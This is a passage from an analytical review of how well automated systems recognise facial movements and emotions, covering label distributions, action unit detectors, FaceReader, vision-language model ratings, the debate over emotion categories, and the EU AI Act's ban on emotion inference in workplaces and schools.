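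Barsoum and colleagues compared four ways of using the ten labels for each FER+ image. Networks trained on the distribution of labels, or on one label drawn at random from the ten each time an image came up in training, scored just over one percentage point higher than a network trained on the majority label. The difference was statistically reliable over five runs of each method. Accepting any emotion that more than 30 per cent of raters had chosen worked less well than either. The true benefit may be larger, since the researchers scored all four networks against the majority label, which gives no credit for predicting the emotions that other raters chose.

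Even with the distributions, the best network did poorly on rare emotions. It labelled most disgusted faces as angry and most contemptuous faces as neutral. The published percentages imply that it got only five of the 19 disgusted faces in the test set right, and one of the 24 contemptuous faces. Changing the label of one disgusted face would move the accuracy for disgust by about five percentage points.

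Label distributions from small panels contain random error because a few raters give only a rough idea of how opinion divides. Wu, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity*, had ten experts relabel each face in a set built from FER2013, and let each expert choose several emotions. They treated the resulting distributions as correct and used smaller panels to imitate poor labels. This tests how well a training method works with labels from small panels, but not whether the ten experts see faces as other people do.

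Cardia Neto and colleagues produced emotion distributions for AffectNet without new raters. AffectNet already has a valence and an arousal value for each hand-labelled face. A 1977 psychological study gave 151 emotion words an average position and a spread on scales of valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a person feels). Cardia Neto and colleagues estimated the missing dominance value for each face, calculated how well the face's position fitted the region for each emotion, and scaled the results to add up to 1. A face rated mildly pleasant and highly aroused might come out as partly happy and partly surprised.

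To check the new labels, the researchers asked 22 people to rate 126 images with one slider per emotion. Averaged over all the images, the two sets of distributions looked much alike. The researchers call this strong evidence for their method, but it is weak evidence about single faces because errors on different faces can cancel out. The average difference per image, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.21. If they calculated it with natural logarithms, 0.21 is about the difference between a face labeled entirely happy and one labeled half happy and half surprised. The largest discrepancies were for contempt, fear and neutral.

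The relabelling reduces the information lost by forcing a mixed expression into a single category, but it keeps the first annotator's errors. The same person chose the emotion and gave the valence and arousal values, using software that warned against unusual combinations, so an annotator who mistook fear for surprise probably gave values for surprise as well. The new numbers also do not measure how much viewers disagree. A value of 0.4 for "happy" means that one person's rating lies fairly near the region for that word, not that 40 per cent of viewers would choose it.

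Cardia Neto and colleagues' models gave a most probable emotion that matched AffectNet's original label at best 43 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for six standard models. The researchers expected a lower figure because they had trained their models on different labels for a different task. The gap could mean that the new labels are worse, or that the standard models have learned the habits of AffectNet's annotators. Deciding between these explanations would require a test set in which many viewers had labelled each face, as in FER+.

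## What the scores of automated systems show

In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office with doors that opened when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). The doors work if the software can detect raised lip corners, whether or not the employee is happy. A program that predicts how a job applicant comes across, or what the applicant feels, needs different evidence. The evidence for automated systems is fairly good for facial movement, improving quickly for perceived emotion, and thin for felt emotion.

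### Action units

*Discrete Facial Encoding* (Tran, Siniukov and colleagues, 2025) puts the average F1 of the best action unit detectors at around 0.7. If a detector and a human coder mark the same number of frames, an F1 of 0.7 means that each misses 30 per cent of the frames the other marks. Some of these disagreements are the coder's mistakes. As shown earlier, even a perfect detector might score only about 0.7 on a rare unit against one coder's labels.

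Tran and colleagues add that most detectors cover only some action units, that rare units are harder to detect, and that performance often drops substantially on recordings unlike the training data. Part of that drop may come from the base rate, because F1 falls when a unit appears less often, even if the detector is just as good. The rest comes from the detector working less well with new cameras, lighting and head positions, or with coders who have different habits.

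The best-known test on ordinary conversation is *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2015), which used video of 80 people talking in groups of three strangers. Human coders scored 25 action units, and the researchers ran their software on the 12 that occurred more than 3 per cent of the time. Software and coders agreed closely on the share of time each person showed each unit, with an average ICC of 0.89. Frame by frame, the average Matthews correlation was 0.61.

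The Matthews correlation is an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no records, and it equals Cohen's kappa when both records mark the same number of frames. If the software and the coder each mark a unit in 10 per cent of frames, a value of 0.61 means that about 65 per cent of the frames marked by one are also marked by the other. The software was therefore better at detecting who smiled most than exactly when they smiled.

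Girard and colleagues also found that, with few exceptions, gender, ethnicity and head position made little difference to the results. But only 15 per cent of the participants, about 12 people, were not white, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference between ethnic groups. The averages also exclude the 13 rarest action units.

### FaceReader against human coders

Skiendziel and colleagues tested FaceReader 7 on much easier material: posed clips of people who had practised in a mirror and repeated each expression until the experimenters were satisfied. They report an average F1 of 0.63 across 20 action units and 480 clips. The highest score was 0.97, for parted lips (AU 25), and the lowest was 0.00, for closed eyes (AU 43).

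The zero results from the method. FACS coders scored one still from each clip, taken at the peak of the expression, whereas the researchers took the software's highest value from anywhere in the clip. FaceReader found closed eyes in 355 clips and the coders found them in one, presumably because most people blinked. The same mismatch will have added false detections of other units, since people can press their lips together on the way into an expression and part them at its peak. The mismatch therefore makes the software look less accurate than it is.

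The article overstates how well FaceReader matches the coders on some action units. FaceReader marked the lip corner puller (AU 12) in 202 clips and the coders marked it in 96. At most 96 of those 202 marks can be right, so precision cannot exceed 0.48, but the article gives a precision of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.72. The published counts and recall imply an F1 of about 0.62, which is below the .70 that Skiendziel and colleagues treat as sufficiently precise. For the lip pressor (AU 24), the same calculation gives an F1 of 0.53 instead of 0.67. The average F1 over all 20 units falls from 0.63 to about 0.60.

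FaceReader also labels emotions, and its label matched the posed emotion in 79 per cent of clips, compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing. Adjusting for each person's neutral face beforehand raised accuracy to 80 per cent. The software recognised every happy pose but only about half of the fearful ones. It labelled a third of the fearful poses as surprised and 14 of the 80 disgusted poses as happy.

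In this test, the software's answer was marked correct if it matched the instruction the person had been given, so even a score of 100 per cent for happiness does not show whether the software can tell that somebody is happy.

### Codes without human coders

Tran and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of FACS coding and the limits of its list of action units. Their method, Discrete Facial Encoding, learns its own set of facial movements from about 350,000 photographs in AffectNet, without using the emotion labels.

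A program called EMOCA first fits a three-dimensional model of a head to each photograph. It describes the shape of the face, the position of the head and the expression with separate sets of numbers, and the researchers keep only the 50 or so that describe the expression. A neural network compresses these into a new list of numbers and replaces the list with the nearest entry in a learned "codebook" of typical patterns. It then calculates the difference between the list and that entry, finds the entry nearest to the difference, and repeats this until it has chosen four entries.

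If the codebook contained the single numbers 1, 3 and 8 instead of lists of numbers, the network would describe 12.4 by repeatedly choosing the closest entry and subtracting it: 8 (leaving 4.4), 3 (leaving 1.4), 1 (leaving 0.4), then 1 again. The real codebook works the same way with whole patterns of movement. The first code gives the rough expression and the later ones refine it. To see what a code means, the researchers draw the face it produces and colour the areas that differ from a neutral face.

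Tran and colleagues counted how often each code occurred in a video and used the counts to predict stress, depression and personality scores. They report that the codes consistently outperformed action units and several large networks trained on images and video. However, the action units came from another program, LibreFace, and such programs make errors. The comparison therefore shows that the new codes beat one automatic detector, which is weaker than the researchers' claim that the codes capture facial behaviour more precisely than FACS. Nobody tested the codes against a human coder's record for the same predictions.

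The method also depends partly on human labels. EMOCA was trained so that the reconstructed face would keep the emotional features that a separate emotion recognition network found in the photograph. Human judgements about which faces look happy or angry have therefore probably influenced which movements the model reproduces well.

Learned codes remove disagreement between coders because the program produces the same codes each time. But a user who doubts a code can't check it against a manual that describes which creases or bulges to look for. Usually the only way to judge learned codes is to see how well they predict something else, such as a viewer's impression or a questionnaire answer, and those measures have the weaknesses described in the earlier sections.

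### Perceived emotion in generated portraits

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, can rate faces without special training. Schuhmann and colleagues tested several on EmoNet-Face-HQ, their set of 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology graduates rated for 40 emotions, and concluded that on average such models did not reliably do better than guessing. Hallmen and colleagues used the same portraits, ratings and weighted kappa, changed only how they asked the question and read the answer, and reached a different conclusion.

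In the original test, each model wrote out its ratings as one list, and the scoring program counted any emotion missing from the list as 0. One of the two prompts demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face. The human raters gave an average of about eight emotions a score above 0, so a model that followed the prompt had to invent many ratings, and each invention counted against it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of −0.001 with this prompt. With the other prompt, which gave worked examples and set no number, it reached 0.432 on the same portraits. (Both figures are for the five emotions on which the human raters agreed best.)

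A written list of emotions loses information even when its length isn't fixed. For one portrait, the model Gemma-4-12B listed ten emotions but left out elation, which was therefore recorded as zero, although three of the four raters had seen it. The model's probability of answering "yes" to elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than for 84 per cent of the other portraits.

Hallmen and colleagues therefore asked the model a separate question for each emotion, "Does this face express X?", and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They used ranks to convert these probabilities to the human raters' scale of 0 to 7. For example, if 20 per cent of the human ratings for elation were above 0, the 80 per cent of portraits with the lowest probabilities would get 0, and the rest would get scores from 1 to 7 in the proportions the raters had used. The researchers worked out this conversion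 on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that no portrait's own ratings affected its score.

They tested eleven models whose weights anyone can download:

| Comparison, on the five most reliable emotions | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Models' written ratings against one human rater (average) | 0.425 |
| One human rater against another | 0.468 |
| Models' "yes" probabilities against one human rater (average) | 0.553 |
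| Mean of three human raters against the fourth | 0.563 |

About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time, and the other half from using the models' probabilities instead of their printed answers. Asking each model the original question 16 times and averaging the replies did not help.

The five emotions were elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. Hallmen and colleagues chose them before scoring any model, because they were the only ones on which Krippendorff's alpha between the raters reached 0.30. Fear fell just short, at 0.298. The raters agreed so little on the other 35 that a model's low score could come from its own errors or from labels that were mostly noise. All eleven models beat the human figure on the full set of 40 as well, but that figure is easy to beat.

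All eleven models were "above expert agreement" on the five emotions, which means that a model's ratings were closer to one rater's than a second rater's were. As the previous section explained, a model can do this by approximating the average opinion, without detecting more in a face than people do. A stricter test compares the model with the average of three raters, which has the same advantage. Only one model predicted the fourth rater's ratings significantly better than that average did, and six were significantly worse.

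Test theory gives a rough estimate of how much the models could still improve. If we treat the weighted kappa as a correlation, a model that exactly predicted the average rating of an unlimited number of such raters would agree with any one of them at about 0.68, the square root of 0.468. The best of the eleven models reached 0.59. On this estimate, the average model does about as well as two human raters combined and costs far less, which makes it useful to someone who would otherwise pay for two.

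The result depends partly on the conversion. When Hallmen and colleagues multiplied each probability by seven and rounded it, the average fell to 0.415, and only two models were significantly above the human figure. Anyone using the method on a new collection therefore needs people to rate some of its faces first. Three of the models also gave no usable probability until the researchers started the answer for them with the word "Answer".

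Gains were much smaller on real photographs. Hallmen and colleagues used 2,052 pictures of 171 people posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral face, and reading probabilities instead of text raised accuracy by three percentage points on average. The advantage disappeared when the neutral faces were excluded. This is a different task because each photograph has one correct answer, and the extra detail in a probability adds little when only the top choice matters.

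The eleven models are small, with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), because the researchers needed access to the probabilities. Nobody has yet scored the strongest models of 2026 this way, and they may well do better. The evidence already supports the claim that general-purpose models can predict how a viewer will interpret a few distinct expressions on a clear, posed-looking portrait about as well as another viewer can. Each portrait showed one cropped face, without the movement or context that a video would supply.

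### Felt emotion

Developers who claim that software detects what people feel should compare its output with what those people report feeling, but few have done so. In Tcherkassof and Dupré's hidden-camera study, Affdex matched people's own reports only 30 per cent of the time.

Two of the datasets that Tran and colleagues used also contain self-reports. One, StressID, has more than 1,200 clips of 65 people under stress, for example while speaking in public, with their ratings of how stressed they were. The researchers grouped the 1-to-10 ratings into two or three levels and trained a model to predict the level. The other has about 73 hours of video of 275 people talking to a virtual interviewer, and their scores on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks.

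Predicting such ratings well would be evidence of something beyond viewers' impressions, unlike predicting the third dataset's personality labels, which record those impressions. But a model could predict stress ratings just by recognizing the task. If most participants found public speaking stressful, a model could score well by detecting mouth movement, without being able to tell a nervous speaker from a calm one. A fairer test would train on some tasks and test on others, or compare people doing the same task. The depression scores cover two weeks, so a model that predicts them perfectly could still be wrong about how the person felt at any moment of the interview.

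The study described earlier, of 45,231 reactions to videos, shows that a program can extract information about feelings from faces when the results are averaged over many people. But a benchmark for felt emotion would have to test predictions about individuals.

### Whether the models discovered the categories they use

In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues examined attempts to use machine learning to settle the old argument over whether emotions are natural kinds with their own expressions. According to a Ukrainian news summary, InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), they compared machine-learning research by people who think emotions are built into the brain with research by people who think the brain constructs them. The models on each side reproduced the assumptions and examples that their makers supplied,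 so their results could not settle the argument.

A supervised classifier can score a face only on the emotions it was trained to label. In 2005, according to Northeastern Global News, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. The figures add up to 100 because the program divided that total among the emotions on its list. If the painter's model had been bored or distracted, the scores could not have shown it, because neither state was on the list.

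High accuracy does not prove that emotions really divide into the categories a model was trained on. Suppose we label everyone under 165 centimetres "short", everyone over 180 "tall" and the rest "medium", and train a model on photographs of people beside a ruler. It could label new people in any country correctly almost every time, although human height has no gaps at 165 or 180 centimetres. Similarly, a network can learn to separate faces that people label "happy" from those they label "surprised", whether or not there is a boundary between the emotions themselves.

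Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed another study's data and showed how much starting assumptions can matter. The original study had matched patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories, using ratings averaged over a group. Westlin and colleagues, who include Barrett, expected each category to vary from one occasion to the next, and chose an analysis that assumed little about how the variation was organised. They did not find the original patterns, but did find significant differences between individuals. The same criticism could apply to their study, since they also observed what they had predicted. They recommend that a hypothesis survive several methods of analysis before anyone takes it seriously, and this applies to both studies.

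This criticism comes from one side of the argument. It shows that a classifier's success at reproducing labels is not evidence for the theory behind them, but it does not show that emotion categories are arbitrary.

### The case for many categories

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner defend the use of machine learning on emotion but reject the traditional list of six emotions. They argue that both sides have spent decades testing too few emotions, usually with one prototype expression for each, and that larger datasets with many kinds of response produce different results. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, their 27 dimensions of emotional experience are at the opposite extreme from accounts that use only two, valence and arousal.

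Cowen and Keltner asked people to rate their responses to a large collection of short videos, then used statistics to work out how many separate dimensions were needed to explain the ratings on which different people agreed. The analysis could have found only two or six dimensions, but it found many more. The categories also blended into one another, for example from anxiety through fear to horror, which fits poorly with the older idea of a few sharply separated emotions. Participants could only use words chosen in advance, so language put some limits on what the study could find.

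Cowen, Keltner and researchers at Google used one neural network to classify the expressions in 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries, and looked at which expressions occurred in which settings, such as weddings and sports. Each of 16 expressions was associated with particular settings, and about 70 per cent of these associations were the same across 12 regions of the world. Lindquist et al. (2022) cite the study as support for the view that human emotions have a shared biological basis.

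Barrett's objection applies only to part of this result, the 16 expression categories and their names, which the network learned from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India. The network was not trained to associate expressions with settings, such as "triumph" with sports events. For half of the videos, the researchers identified the setting from written titles and descriptions, so the faces could not have influenced that identification. If the expression categories were meaningless, they should not be associated with the same kinds of occasion on several continents.

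The study contains no reports of what the people in the videos felt. People might laugh at weddings in Brazil and Japan because they are joyful, or because weddings in both places call for laughter, as Fridlund's account of faces as social signals would predict. People are probably also more expressive in uploaded videos than in the rest of life. The findings support software that uses a face together with its setting to guess what sort of event is going on, but a recruiter can't use them to estimate how often a person with a given expression has the emotion it is named after.

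Cowen later founded Hume AI, which sells models of this kind. Hallmen and colleagues applied their scoring method to the published output of the company's face model. On the five best categories, the model's agreement with a human rater was 0.463, almost exactly the same as another human rater's. That is a respectable score for predicting viewers' impressions.

According to InternetUA, Barrett and her colleagues want researchers to analyse the same varied data under different theories, and to include voice, words and context. Cowen and Keltner could accept this approach. The data would need reports from the people filmed to help measure felt emotion. Otherwise both camps would be comparing ways of predicting what viewers write.

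### The European Union's restriction

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has since February 2025 prohibited selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so an employer in the EU may not use software to infer from a webcam interview whether an applicant is anxious or enthusiastic.

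The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, express serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems. They note that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does so differently at different times. They list three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett, Adolphs and their co-authors used the same three criteria to judge the evidence on facial expressions in 2019. Better benchmark scores would weaken this scientific case but not the recitals' other objections, which are that the systems are intrusive, may discriminate, and would be used by employers and schools on people with much less power.

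The exception for medical and safety uses fits the second set of reasons better than the first. Using a program in a hospital does not make it better at recognizing sadness than it was in an office. The exception makes sense if lawmakers thought an imperfect tool might help patients enough to justify the intrusion, but would not help applicants enough.

The Act also separates movement from emotion, much as FACS does. Under its recitals, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if it is used to infer an emotion. Physical states such as pain and fatigue also fall outside the definition, so a system that warns a tired driver does not need the safety exception. The ban would probably not cover Beijing's smile-operated doors if they were used in the EU, but it would cover a program that counted the same smiles to find out which employees were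 unhappy.

The definition covers identifying or inferring a person's emotions from biometric data, but does not specify whether this includes predicting the emotion that others perceive. A firm could describe its software as estimating the impression an applicant makes, even though the output might be identical to that of a program sold as detecting happiness. The more careful description makes no difference if a recruiter reads "82 per cent happy" on the screen and treats it as a fact about the applicant.

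Outside workplaces and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. A shop may therefore analyse customers' faces, subject to those duties and to data protection law. Developers who must document such a product's accuracy will need to choose a kind of reference label to measure it against, and a score against viewers' labels would be the easiest to obtain.
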